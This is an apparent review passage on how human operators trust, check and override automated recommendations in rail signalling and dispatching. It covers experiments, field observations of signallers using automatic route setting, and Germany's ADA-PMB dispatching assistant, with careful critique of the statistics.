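*The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) uses the second order to measure how far advice influences people. Participants give an answer on a slider, see the AI's recommendation, and answer again. The distance between the two answers is the measure of influence. In a control room, this method would distinguish a dispatcher who planned to send the stopping train first but switched to the express on the system's advice from one who had already chosen the express.

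Chen and colleagues also had everyone answer alone first, yet participants still gave up nearly half of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Forming a view first is evidently not enough to prevent over-reliance. The experiment cannot show whether it helps at all, because no group saw the advice first. The participants were not controllers, and experienced dispatchers might hold on more firmly to their answers, whether right or wrong.

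Requiring dispatchers to enter a decision before seeing each recommendation would be slow, and pointless in the many cases where the answer is obvious. GridOptions takes less effort because operators see the problem before they add the proposed plans, but do not have to commit to a solution first. A rail screen could similarly show a conflict on the time-distance graph and hide the recommended order until the dispatcher opens it.

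That arrangement relies on the operator knowing when the software goes wrong. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes a useful way to test this. Participants decided whether to carry out landing trajectories proposed by an AI that was right 60% of the time and always failed in certain weather. The researchers could compare information about the surroundings with explanations, and examine whether people noticed the AI's errors and learned when to expect them. A rail version could use an assistant that gives bad advice whenever a platform is closed. An accuracy of 60% would be unrealistically low for a product in service, but it would provide enough bad advice to study.

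### Reasons, comparisons or no explanation

Showing the reason for a suggestion should help an operator reject advice based on outdated information. If the reason is "Held for the 10:14 express", a signaller who knows that the 10:14 has been cancelled can reject the suggestion. But a plausible reason can also make bad advice more persuasive, so explanations could increase or reduce reliance.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?", which is how people usually ask for reasons. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built such explanations for software that steers ships away from collisions. The software gives every possible course τ a total cost in situation S, which is a sum of separate costs f for such things as collision risk, breaking the rules of navigation and leaving the planned route:

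φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

It recommends the course τ* with the lowest total cost. To explain why it recommends τ* over an alternative τ′, it picks the individual cost that is lower for τ* by the largest amount. It then describes that cost in a short sentence, in terms a navigator uses, such as how close the ships will come to each other.

The example of two trains at a junction shows a weakness in this method. If the express goes first, the cost is 0 for the express and 3 for the stopping train. If the stopping train goes first, the cost is 4 for the express and 0 for the stopping train. The software recommends sending the express first and explains that this avoids a cost of 4. The explanation leaves out the cost of 3 to the stopping train, so a decision with a margin of 1 looks much clearer than it is. The method always selects a point in favour of the recommendation, whereas evaluative AI would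 also give the point against it.

In the experiment, four experienced deck officers each watched four simulated ship encounters and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. All four accepted it in the first two encounters, which involved one other ship. In the third, with two ships approaching head-on, three declined because they wanted to talk to the other ships and take a course that broke a navigation rule. One officer declined in the fourth.

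The acceptance rate was therefore 12 out of 16, but Jose and colleagues did not score whether the decisions were right and did not include a condition without explanations. The officers liked the explanations, especially the comparison with another manoeuvre, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and indicated that the explanations added to their work. One officer ignored the explanations in the simplest encounter because the course on the map was clear enough, while another thought explanations could save time in complicated encounters. Three wanted to choose the alternative manoeuvre themselves.

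The officers could pause and rewind the video, so the experiment shows little about decisions under time pressure. Ships can also take many courses and speeds, whereas a signaller usually has a few routes and an interlocking that keeps trains apart. The third encounter is still relevant to rail because the officers declined the suggestion for a reason outside the software's calculation, which no explanation of that calculation could have covered. A signaller might likewise reject a train order that looks good because a driver has just phoned about a door fault.

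Explanations like these at least come from the costs the software used. A learned policy such as Maze-Flatland's has no list of costs, so a separate program has to produce the explanation afterwards. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), engineers at the rail manufacturer Alstom, warn in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that such explanations may misrepresent the model's reasoning. For safety-related uses, they recommend models that people can interpret directly, such as small decision trees. An operator who checks advice against an inaccurate explanation could be less able to spot a mistake than one who checks it against the track diagram.

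Studies of contrastive explanations have often measured users' opinions, which don't show whether any added trust was deserved. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) found that some explanations of a robot's plan increased users' reported trust and others reduced it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), on software that plans from explicit beliefs and goals, randomly assigned people to a full explanation, a contrastive one or none, and asked about trust and preference.

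### An operator who rejected the advice

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) came closer to observing correct rejection, although with only one participant. He solved seven problems in a replica of an American grid control room, with and without a recommendation system called ACAT. Each problem began with the loss of a line or transformer, and he had to keep voltages and flows within limits.

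ACAT listed actions for the operator to take. It often recommended cutting off customers' electricity, which operators treat as a last resort, and did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power plants. He solved every problem without cutting anyone off, so he was right to reject that part of the advice. He could do so because he knew the usual practice.

In five of the seven problems, he trusted ACAT less than his written procedures on every part of the questionnaire, by about one point on a five-point scale. He was slower with ACAT in four problems, and in one of them took almost twice as long. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it. One reason was that ACAT identified places by numbers from the computer model, while operators know substations by name. A rail assistant that referred to "section 4127" instead of "platform 3" would cause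 the same difficulty, even if it gave good reasons.

Wenskovitch and colleagues argue that ACAT improved a participant's solutions to some problems even though he didn't trust it, which would be under-reliance. In one of them, the penalty for disturbing the grid fell from 369 to 182 with ACAT. But he had already seen the problem, and his penalty was 285 when he repeated it without ACAT, so practice may explain much of the improvement. They also report that he avoided using ACAT in many of the problems where it was available, so better results on those problems may not be due to its advice.

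The study is useful for finding faults in a prototype, but it cannot show how often operators in general would reject bad advice. ACAT was at such an early stage that its faults may have been unusually easy to notice. Advice that made just one more train late than necessary would be harder to catch.

### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure could help operators to decide which advice to check. Suppose a recommendation is right with probability p, following it when wrong costs L minutes of delay, and checking it costs k minutes but always reveals a mistake. Checking is worthwhile if

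(1 − p) × L > k

With L = 8 and k = 0.5, a recommendation with 90% confidence is worth checking, because the expected loss is 0.8 minutes. At 95% the expected loss is 0.4 minutes, so accepting immediately is better. This comparison works only if the confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the recommendations marked "90%" are right. If the figures are too high, the display encourages dispatchers to rely on it too much. If they are too low, dispatchers will waste time checking good advice or start to ignore it.

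In the diabetes experiment, Chen and colleagues showed 18 people the AI's confidence next to their own. Their accuracy increased significantly (p = 0.004), while their reported trust fell slightly, from 5.2 to 5.0, a change that could easily be chance. This kind of display may therefore improve decisions without making people trust the system more. Neither asking people questions about the advice nor asking them to state their own confidence significantly improved accuracy.

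Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again, because participants saw each question three times, first without help, then with plain advice and finally with the extra display. The paper is also inconsistent about which explanations improved performance: text in its summary but pictures in its results. The task was choosing a meal, which differs from rail control, where operators take telephone calls and trains keep moving while they think.

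A rail assistant's confidence can also mislead because it depends on the data the assistant receives. In the passing-loop example, the agent could be very confident that train B was about to arrive because it had no report of the breakdown. A high confidence figure would then discourage the dispatcher from checking on train B. Showing the age of the data beside the figure would help.

Confidence can also determine when the software alerts the operator. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal for electricity grids in which an AI agent raises an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. The same warning could help a signaller supervising automatic routes, who would otherwise have to watch every decision. As with other alarms, making it more sensitive would also produce more false alarms.

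### Approval before action or action unless vetoed

Software that needs approval does nothing until the operator responds, while software subject to a veto acts unless the operator stops it. Requiring approval should therefore leave more good advice unused, and relying on a veto should let more bad advice take effect.

Suppose a dispatcher on the telephone misses 10 out of 100 recommendations, eight good and two bad. Each good one would save g minutes, and each bad one would lose b minutes. If recommendations need approval, the missed ones are not carried out, and 8g minutes are lost. If recommendations are carried out unless vetoed, 2b minutes are lost. Approval is therefore better when b is more than four times g. But dispatchers are busiest during disruption, when the software may also be least reliable. If five of the ten missed recommendations are bad, approval is better when b is greater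 than g.

There seems to be no experiment comparing approval with a veto in control rooms, either in rail or in the most closely related fields. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a simulated chemical plant where participants had to acknowledge the AI's suggestion and then set the controller themselves. The comparison group received no suggestions, so the experiment tests the value of advice but not the value of approval. The maritime study also used approval, with officers either approving a manoeuvre or taking over the ship.

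Some control rooms let the system carry out its decisions as well as make them. The Swiss grid operator Swissgrid describes an AI tool that decides how much reserve power the grid needs, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while operators keep an overview. That may suit small, frequent adjustments that the next adjustment can correct, but a train sent down the wrong branch is much harder to bring back.

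ARS is more like a system that acts unless the signaller vetoes it than one that waits for approval, but without a stored plan on the screen, the signaller may see nothing to veto. A fair trial of the two arrangements in signalling would have to show the pending route and allow the same time to respond in both. It would also need telephone calls during some of the decisions, because the arrangements differ most when the signaller doesn't respond to the pending route.

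## Field observation of signallers working with automatic route setting

The screen does not show which route ARS will set next, so signallers watch the trains, work out what ARS will probably do and decide whether to act first. Balfe and colleagues studied how signallers handle this on ordinary shifts by sitting with them at their workstations and recording their activity every five seconds.

The researchers made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, at eight workstations in four signalling centres. They watched 21 signallers, three of them twice. All were men with at least five years' experience of ARS. The observations were part of the research for Balfe's thesis, which names the centres as York, Liverpool Street, Ashford and Tyneside. The data were at least seven years old when the article appeared in 2018.

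Every observation ran from about 16:30 to 18:00, so the timetable was almost the same for all three sessions at each workstation. Thirteen of the 24 sessions had no problems, and eight had problems that the signallers said made little or no difference to their work. Only three had a larger problem, such as a faulty track circuit. The results therefore describe normal running, whereas in the simulator experiment a platform closed halfway through.

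### What signallers did with their time

Each five-second entry assigned the signaller's activity to one category. Monitoring meant only watching the screens. Intervening meant pressing the trackerball's button or using the ARS keyboard. Planning covered looking at the timetable or at the systems that show delays, and communicating covered telephone calls and conversations about current traffic. Anything unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper or making tea, counted as quiet time. The Tyneside observations had an extra category because signallers there also operated level crossings by camera.

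| Activity | Mean share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

On average, signallers spent about eight of the 90 minutes intervening. Trackerball interventions, by far the most common kind, lasted eight seconds on average, so eight minutes amounts to roughly 60 interventions, or one every minute and a half. That is a lot of intervention, given that the software can run every timetabled train by itself when nothing goes wrong.

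Signallers differed widely even at the same workstation. At one Liverpool Street workstation, quiet time averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Liverpool Street had a reputation for relying heavily on ARS, but its two workstations had the lowest and highest average intervention of the eight, at 4% and 13%.

Balfe and colleagues conclude that how much a signaller monitors and intervenes depends more on the individual than on the workstation. Their observations of the three signallers they watched twice give mixed support for this. One divided his time in almost the same way at two York workstations. Another differed between sessions, but there was disruption during one of them. The third worked at the same Tyneside workstation on two days when everything reportedly ran smoothly, yet he intervened much more on one day than on the other, and the researchers could not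 explain why. A single 90-minute session may therefore not show how a particular person usually works.

The accuracy of the record also depends on the observer. The article reports that two observers chose the same category for 80% of the five-second entries. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

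Kappa was 0.65, which implies chance agreement of about 43%. Balfe's thesis also reports three earlier checks, with agreement of 65–67% and kappas of 0.52–0.55. The second observer knew less about signalling and had counted use of the planning systems' keyboards as intervention. Agreement improved once she knew which keyboard controlled ARS, so the method works, but only for an observer who knows the equipment.

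### Active and passive monitoring

During a pilot at Liverpool Street, the researchers noticed that signallers' posture changed as they watched the screens. They could distinguish five positions:

- sitting up, with a hand on the trackerball, staring at one place
- sitting up, with a hand on the trackerball, scanning the screens
- sitting up, with the hand elsewhere
- sitting back, but clearly following the traffic
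- sitting back, often with hands behind the head, and possibly not looking at the screens at all

Recording all five every few seconds would have been too difficult, so the researchers reduced them to the two categories they also used in the simulator experiment, active (sitting up) and passive (sitting back). Signallers spent 27% of the time monitoring passively and 21% monitoring actively. Passive spells were also longer, averaging 27 seconds compared with 13 for active ones.

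Signallers often adopted the first position while waiting for the right moment to intervene. Active monitoring in general was more common between interventions, while passive monitoring tended to alternate with quiet time. Balfe and colleagues infer that signallers sit back when they expect no decisions for a while. Interventions frequently followed a passive spell, so the signallers must have been taking in some information. But the researchers could record only the problems that signallers acted on, so they had no count of those that signallers missed while sitting back.

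In Balfe's interviews, signallers said that while monitoring they followed particular trains that often caused trouble, checked that each train had two green signals ahead, and watched the approaches to busy junctions. They paid less attention to stretches of line without points, where ARS had no choice of route. They also kept a general picture of the area and noticed when something on the screen had not changed as expected. A signaller could probably do this while sitting back, which would explain how passive monitoring can lead to an intervention.

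All the signallers returned to the screens regularly. The longest absence from a workstation was 2 minutes 55 seconds, and the longest quiet period at the desk was 4 minutes 35 seconds. Balfe suspects that some would have spent more time away if nobody had been watching. The researcher's presence also affected quiet time because two signallers spent much of their sessions talking to her.

### Steering ARS without switching it off

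Only one of the 21 signallers chose not to use ARS. The others let it set most routes and stepped in when they wanted something different. They had several ways to do this, and each left them with different work afterwards.

| What the signaller does | Trains affected | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a route before ARS does | One | None, unless the train needs another route by hand |
| Takes a train out of ARS | One | Setting all its later routes |
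| Turns ARS off over part of the track | All trains there | Setting every route until ARS is on again |
| Places a reminder on a signal | All trains that need a route to or from that signal | Removing the reminder |
| Gives a train a special timing pattern | One | None, if the pattern fits |

A special timing pattern is a ready-made timetable for a common journey across the area. If a freight train arrives without an entry in the database, the signaller can type its code and the name of a pattern, and ARS will route it. One signaller called this an excellent way to reduce his workload. But a workstation might have dozens of patterns, and signallers forgot the ones they rarely used.

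Turning ARS off over part of the track takes one click, and one signaller at a quieter workstation preferred it to placing reminders. Doing this at a busy workstation could leave a signaller with many trains to route by hand. Most signallers in the observations set routes with the trackerball or placed reminders, which let them change one decision while ARS handled everything else.

Because signallers have to act without seeing what ARS is about to do, some of their interventions may be unnecessary. If a signaller sets a route for an express 20 seconds before ARS would have set the same one, he has changed only the timing. He may never find out that ARS would have set it, because ARS no longer has to make the decision. The observer cannot tell either, so the 9% includes both corrections and precautions.

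The article describes interventions as "disuse" of the automation, but some had nothing to do with distrust. After each session, the researchers asked signallers why they had intervened. Common reasons were to deal with late trains, put trains in the right order and move trains out of a depot. Another reason was to let a second train into an occupied platform, which ARS is not allowed to do. Some signallers did say they had set routes by hand because they did not trust ARS to do it.

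Dutch signallers can control their software more directly, according to research that Balfe cites. During disruption, they change the timetable and the software sets routes to the new plan, so they do not have to try to block its decisions one at a time.

### Trust among those who intervened less

After the observations, the signallers rated 19 statements about ARS from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Balfe's thesis gives the averages, some of which appear here:

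| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| ARS performs well in normal conditions | 4.57 |
| ARS is always available | 4.14 |
| I understand how ARS works | 4.10 |
| I understand why ARS makes its decisions | 3.10 |
| ARS gives explicit information about what it intends to do | 3.05 |
| I trust ARS | 2.90 |
| ARS signals trains as competently as a signaller | 2.29 |
| ARS performs well in disturbed conditions | 1.67 |

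So the signallers depended all afternoon on software they did not particularly trust. This is less surprising given that they knew when ARS worked well and trusted the interlocking to keep trains apart.

To compare trust with behaviour, the researchers ranked signallers against others at the same workstation and sorted them into low, medium and high groups. Ranking all the signallers together might have filled the high group with people from the busiest workstations. After the researchers left out repeat observations and two disrupted sessions, 19 signallers remained. Eight were in the low group for intervention and five in the high group.

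Signallers who intervened less agreed more strongly than the high-intervention group that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also agreed more strongly that they could rely on it, that it would cope with unfamiliar situations, and that they trusted it overall. They were less likely to call it very unpredictable. Signallers with more quiet time agreed more strongly that ARS was easy to understand, and had more confidence in its decisions when they were unsure about them. The high and low monitoring groups did not differ significantly on any statement, although the researchers had expected distrustful signallers to monitor more.

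The signallers who intervened less also agreed more that ARS gives explicit information about its intentions, which is surprising because everyone used essentially the same system. They may have queried it more often or learned to interpret its answers. Or they may have liked ARS in general and rated it favourably on everything. If so, the questionnaire measured one broad attitude to ARS more than separate beliefs about feedback, understanding and reliability.

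### Whether understanding matters most

Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding and feedback may matter more for trust in real safety-critical systems than reliability or competence, which had been the main influences in laboratory experiments. This would be important for interface design, because a better screen can improve understanding but cannot make the software more reliable. However, the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than one would expect from the number of significant results.

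The researchers compared high and low groups on 19 statements for each of three activities, which makes 57 tests. With a 5% threshold, the number of significant results to expect by chance is

57 × 0.05 = 2.85

Nine results were significant, seven of them for intervention, where chance alone would produce about one. So there is probably some connection between intervening and attitudes to ARS. But the same people answered all the statements, so the tests are not independent, and one general difference in attitude could produce several significant results.

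The tests also cannot show which statements matter. The article mentions no correction for the number of tests, and none of the nine results would remain significant under a strict one. The largest difference has a p-value of about 0.016, but a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.001. Even a correction for only the 19 tests for intervention would set the threshold at 0.0026.

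The small groups also make the absence of a significant difference hard to interpret. With eight people in one group and five in the other, a difference is significant only if it exceeds

2.20 × √(1/8 + 1/5) ≈ 1.25 standard deviations

For many of the statements, that is more than a full point on a five-point scale. A real but moderate link between reliability and intervention could easily have gone undetected. Two of the three statements about understanding differed significantly between the intervention groups, as did one of the statements about reliability, but this does not establish that understanding has the larger effect.

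Reliability might also seem unimportant here because it varied little between signallers. In laboratory experiments, researchers can make the automation fail more often for some participants or at some times to see how trust changes. In the signalling centres, ARS rarely broke down for anyone. All the signallers agreed that it worked well in normal conditions, and most thought it worked badly during disruption. A belief that nearly everyone shares cannot explain why some intervene more than others. If ARS began to fail every afternoon at one centre, reliability might quickly become the most important influence on trust there. Balfe's thesis similarly suggests that signallers have similar views of how competent ARS is but differ in how well they can predict it.

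The direction of causation is also uncertain. Signallers who understand ARS may intervene less because they know when it will make the right decision. But they filled in the questionnaire after the session, so correcting ARS many times might have led some of them to rate it lower. Some signallers may also prefer to do things themselves, which could lead them both to intervene more and to think less of the software.

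The signallers assessed their own understanding of ARS. Six disagreed that it always makes the same decision in the same circumstances. Balfe points out that it does, because it follows fixed rules, and takes their answers as a sign that they did not fully know the rules. As in the interviews, nobody compared signallers' predictions with what ARS did.

Two sessions could also have affected the small groups. The analysis included the signaller who was not using ARS, so his ordinary route-setting counted as intervention. It also included only one of the two days for the Tyneside signaller whose behaviour had changed so much, and the other day might have put him in a different group.

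### What observers can learn about the screen

The signalling centres had local habits that a standard simulator exercise would probably miss. At York, signallers printed a simplified timetable every day and crossed off each train as it passed. Nobody required this, and none of the signallers observed at the other centres did it. Balfe saw no clear benefit except that signallers could write changes on the sheet. A designer who moved the timetable onto a screen might remove a convenient place for notes without realising anyone used it.

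Signallers also seemed to use whatever information was easy to access. At Liverpool Street, the workstation itself had a map that coloured trains by lateness, while two workstations shared the terminal for looking up individual trains. Signallers there used the map much more. At one Ashford workstation, signallers had to leave a signalling screen to see ARS's answers to their queries, and the researchers never saw anyone do so. This is only weak evidence for putting such information on the main display, because signallers rarely read these answers at the other centres either, and the Ashford workstation was less demanding.

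The categories recorded what signallers did but not why. To pass the time, one signaller looked up Eurostar trains, which he was not responsible for, and this counted as planning. Others checked the trains they or their colleagues would take home. A display that reduced planning time might therefore have removed useful work or just a pastime.

The researchers did not measure how much delay each intervention prevented or caused. A signaller who intervened 1% of the time might have understood ARS very well or let it make poor decisions, so the observations cannot show whether a screen that reduced intervention would be an improvement. The researchers also did not compare the existing ARS screen with one that displays the next route, so the observations cannot show how signallers would respond to such a screen.

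A field study can identify a promising design to test experimentally. Charles (2014), in *Using cognitive artefacts to aid decision-making in railway signalling operations*, did this with a graphical tool that signallers had made to manage trains in station areas. She interviewed and observed signallers to learn how they planned, then ran an experiment in which participants with the graphical tool managed disruption more efficiently than those with a list. The experiment tested a planning aid rather than a display of ARS's planned actions, but unlike Balfe and colleagues' observations, it could compare two ways of presenting information.

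## Dispatching assistants in pilot and daily use

Unlike ARS, the German assistant ADA-PMB only gives advice. Dispatchers have used it on live traffic since 2020, so its developers can report where in daily work its advice is not carried out.

The first pilot covered part of the Berlin S-Bahn, where trains run at similar speeds. Richta (2025), who leads the work on ADA-PMB at DB InfraGO, reports that the first pilot with mixed traffic began in November 2022 between Frankfurt and Hanau, on a line with about 500 long-distance, regional and freight trains a day. Others followed around Stuttgart and Munich and in north-west Germany. Richta lists the Berlin pilot as ended but gives no reason.

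### From a snapshot to a telephone call

Each calculation starts from a snapshot of train positions, the timetable, closed track and the routes that signallers have already set. For each train, the software works out which paths the train could take and how it could brake and accelerate along them. In a simplified example from Zieger and Richta, a train has ten possible speed profiles between two signals, because it may have to stop at a signal and start again. The optimiser then looks for the paths, speeds and train order that give the least total delay at scheduled stops, weighted by each train's priority.

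It has 60 seconds to do this, which is often too short to find the best plan and prove that it is the best. The software therefore accepts a plan that is provably close. Let U be the weighted delay in the best plan found so far, and L a lower limit that no plan can beat. The usual measure of the distance between them is

gap = (U − L) / U

ADA-PMB uses the plan only if the gap is no more than 10%. Suppose the best plan the solver has found has 100 weighted minutes of delay. If the solver has proved that no plan could have fewer than 92, the gap is 8% and the software uses the plan. If it has proved only that no plan could have fewer than 85, the gap is 15% and the software discards the plan, even though it may be the best possible.

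When the solver runs out of time, the dispatcher gets no new advice, so an empty window could mean either that the solver failed or that there is no conflict to solve. Zieger and Richta give the example of a quality target that requires at least 90% of calculations at peak times to reach the 10% gap. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports a calculation every minute, so six calculations an hour could fail and the system would still meet that target. The screen should show when a calculation has failed, because a dispatcher who thinks an empty window means there are no conflicts may stop looking for them.

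The 10% limit also applies to the whole area, not to each recommendation. In a plan with 100 weighted minutes of delay, one badly chosen train order could cause nearly ten of them unnecessarily and the plan would still pass. The proof covers only what the model includes. ADA-PMB doesn't take into account whether two trains share a driver or a vehicle, partly because it lacks the data. A dispatcher who knows that the driver of a late train has to take over another train may be right to refuse a plan that is optimal in the model.

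The traffic situation can change while ADA-PMB calculates a plan. For example, a signaller may have set a route for a slower train just before the software recommends letting a faster one overtake it. ADA-PMB therefore compares the finished plan with current train positions and follows it as closely as the new situation allows. It then turns the plan into recommendations, such as letting one train overtake another, using a different platform track or changing the order of trains where two lines merge.

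Each recommendation shows the trains, the place and the time left, which Richta describes as the time left to contact the signaller. This is more useful to a dispatcher than the time until the trains meet. The dispatcher can rate the recommendation anonymously with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Anonymity probably makes criticism easier, but a thumbs-down could mean the advice was wrong, came too late or was too much trouble to carry out.

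### Advice that depends on other advice

Older methods resolve conflicts between two trains at a time, and each solution can cause another conflict further along the line. Richta (2023) says in *Automatische Dispositionsassistenz auf Grundlage Produktionsmodell Betrieb ADA-PMB für mehr Pünktlichkeit* that ADA-PMB avoids these further conflicts by planning for all trains at once.

That holds only if dispatchers carry out the whole plan, but they receive it as separate recommendations. Suppose the plan is for an express to overtake a stopping train, and for an oncoming freight train to wait for the express at the next passing place. If the dispatcher follows only the second recommendation, the freight train waits while the express follows the stopping train slowly towards it. A screen could prevent this by linking the two recommendations, or by recalculating the second as soon as the dispatcher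 rejects the first.

The same problem can arise between areas. Zieger and Richta address outdated forecasts at a border by passing the optimiser's result from one area into the next area's calculation. But this result is a recommendation, and the first dispatcher may reject it. The second dispatcher could then receive advice based on a train order that will not occur. Neighbouring areas also run their calculations at different times, so their plans may take several calculations to agree. Until they do, advice could change for reasons that neither dispatcher can see.

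### A separate window or the main display

When the advice appears in a separate window, dispatchers have to find the trains and call the signaller, which takes time they lack when there are many conflicts. In an invented example, each recommendation takes two minutes to find, check and pass on, and five arrive together, each with five minutes left to act on it. The dispatcher has time for only two. A log would record two recommendations as followed and three as not followed, although the dispatcher may have agreed with all five.

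The planned version puts advice on the main display and adds a digital link to the signaller. This removes the search and most of the calls, because the two need to talk only if they disagree.

However, people on a telephone call also exchange information they had not planned to share. A signaller who hears that the express will overtake might mention that its driver has just reported a door fault. With a digital message, the signaller has to recognise that the fault matters and reject the recommendation. Attaching a short reason to the rejection would preserve some of this exchange and save the dispatcher from calling to find out what was wrong.

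Two people checking the same advice can catch more mistakes than one, but only if both check. If the dispatcher catches half of the bad recommendations and the signaller catches half of the rest, a quarter get through. That rises to half if the signaller accepts everything, assuming that the dispatcher has already checked. Showing the signaller who approved the advice could make unchecked acceptance more likely, because a colleague's name may be more persuasive than the software's.

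On some lines, signallers work without a dispatcher. Richta reports that such signallers first used ADA-PMB on parts of the Munich–Lindau line, where the pilot began in March 2025 and use in the signal boxes grew over the summer. Because the line has single-track sections, the developers added a new kind of advice on moving the place where two trains pass. The software gives these signallers help they didn't have before, but no second person reviews its advice. They also have to authorise movements and deal with drivers, so a recommendation may arrive when they can't look at it.

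### Seven out of ten in Frankfurt

The only substantial figures on use come from merging points between Frankfurt and Hanau, where a DB InfraGO team that deals with bottlenecks examined the advice on train order. According to Richta, the advice was followed 7,183 times and not followed 3,048 times, a rate of about 70%. When it was followed, trains gained an average of about 100 seconds against the timetable.

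Richta does not explain how the team determined whether dispatchers had followed a recommendation. The result refers to trains running as ADA-PMB suggested, so the team may have compared the advice with the actual order of trains. If so, the 70% includes cases where the dispatcher had already chosen the same order and never looked at the window. The figure would then measure agreement with the advice, which the experiments on advice had to separate from reliance on it.

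The figure also does not show how many of the 3,048 departures from the advice were mistakes. Some dispatchers may have rejected bad advice or run out of time.

The gain of 100 seconds is hard to interpret for a related reason. Dispatchers use less advice when conflicts accumulate, which is also when trains lose most time. A comparison of trains that followed the advice with trains that did not could therefore be partly a comparison of quiet and busy periods. In the following invented case, the advice makes no difference to any train:

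| | Advice followed | Advice not followed | Delay per train in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet periods | 90 trains | 10 trains | 1 minute |
| Busy periods | 50 trains | 50 trains | 5 minutes |

The average delays are then:

followed: (90 × 1 + 50 × 5) / 140 ≈ 2.4 minutes

not followed: (10 × 1 + 50 × 5) / 60 ≈ 4.3 minutes

Trains that followed the advice appear to do 114 seconds better, with 70% of the advice followed, although the software achieved nothing. The Frankfurt team used a statistical estimate that may have allowed for differences in traffic, but Richta gives no details of it. The effect also varied widely by location. It was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station and the north side of Hanau, where the team assessed trains at the start or end of their run.

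DB InfraGO could find out whether the advice reduces delays by hiding it on randomly chosen days and comparing the delays of all trains on days with and without it, whether or not dispatchers followed the recommendations. The comparison would also include any harm from advice that dispatchers should have refused. It would not show whether dispatchers understood the traffic better, which would require testing them directly.

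Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a German task force on rail reliability, reports improvements of "up to" 100 seconds per train on pilot lines. This is a much weaker claim than an average of 100 seconds, which would mean that many trains gained more if the gains varied widely. Richta's slides are closer to the measurement, but she marked them as a draft.

### Status in 2026

In March 2026 the task force wrote that dispatching in Germany still depended entirely on the judgement of individual staff, and that nobody used AI methods for it outside pilots. It expects at least ten pilot lines during 2026. DB InfraGO is to connect ADA-PMB to the dispatching system by early 2027 and then begin a staged roll-out, adding another 10 to 20 sections of line from 2027. According to an undated Trackopedia report, the system has already been rolled out in four regions but only gives advice, and the integrated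 version is due at the end of 2027.

Zieger and Richta made the integrated display depend on the launch of a new control system called PRISMA. Richta's later slides instead show the recommendations in LeiDis-D, a dispatching system where the dispatcher can approve or reject them. Much of the remaining work is more basic. The task force lists wireless connections, computers and a view of the line for signal boxes that lack them, because a signaller can't receive digital advice without a screen.

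The task force also wants the assistant to show its rules and decisions to train companies, because they find some dispatching decisions opaque and this has caused distrust. A component called the negotiator would let companies submit proposals. For example, a company might prefer to delay one of its trains to protect a connection, a preference the optimiser could not know about. The dispatcher would need to see whether a recommendation came from the optimiser or from a company's request, since the reasons for accepting it are different. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is responsible for checking that the tool is neutral between companies.

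ADA-PMB is intended for routine dispatching. For serious failures, the task force recommends prepared plans that specify which trains will run, where they will turn back and which diversions they will use. DB InfraGO would agree on these plans with the train companies beforehand and put them into force "at the push of a button". Because the plans would take account of crews and vehicles, they may fit real situations better than the contingency plans in ARS. The task force reports that some already work well on the Munich S-Bahn. But dispatchers won't use these plans either if they have to search through dozens of them while trains are queuing.

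### Control by re-planning in Sweden

Swedish researchers have tried to avoid separate recommendations. In *Future train traffic control: control by re-planning* (2006), Kauppi, Wikström, Sandblad and Andersson described a control room in which the operator's main task is to keep a plan up to date. The resulting display, STEG, is an electronic time-distance graph. Swedish traffic controllers, who do the work of both a dispatcher and a signaller, edit the lines on the graph to change when a train runs, which track it uses or where it meets another train.

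The graph is the plan itself rather than a forecast, and the controller edits it by moving lines. The display marks any conflict a move creates, and the controller keeps adjusting until the plan works. Automation then sets the routes at the right time. Because the automation must not alter the plan, the controller doesn't have to guess what it will do next, whereas a signaller using ARS does.

Controllers used the STEG display for live traffic at the Norrköping and Boden control centres, which is evidence that people can run a real railway by editing a graph. This use does not show that they notice more problems or make better decisions than they would with recommendations. Showing that would require comparing the two approaches on the same traffic.

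### Editing a plan or judging advice

In the passing-loop example, train B has broken down at East, and the best response is for train A to continue to East and pass B there. An assistant like ADA-PMB displays a recommendation to move the passing place there. The dispatcher accepts it, and the job takes seconds if the digital link exists.

With a shared plan, the controller would extend A's line to East. The extended line would then cross B's on the single track, so the controller would hold B back until A had arrived. If a third train needed the platform that A was about to occupy, a new conflict would appear there. This takes longer, but the controller has seen why B must wait and what else the change affects. Bainbridge's manual operators remembered their earlier predictions and decisions, and a controller who has made the plan has similar knowledge to draw on when the plan fails.

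Everyone can also work from the same plan. A neighbouring controller sees that A is coming through early, and software for passengers or drivers can use the same times. Under the present German arrangement, an agreement reached by telephone is at first known only to the two people who made it.

The weakness of a shared plan is that somebody has to keep it up to date. If a Swedish controller is too busy to update the graph, the automation keeps executing a plan that no longer makes sense, whereas if a German dispatcher ignores a recommendation, the trains continue in the order they would have had without it. Editing the graph also doesn't help the controller find a good solution. With two trains, the controller can find one by trial and error, but with thirty late trains around Frankfurt, an optimiser may find an order that nobody would think of.

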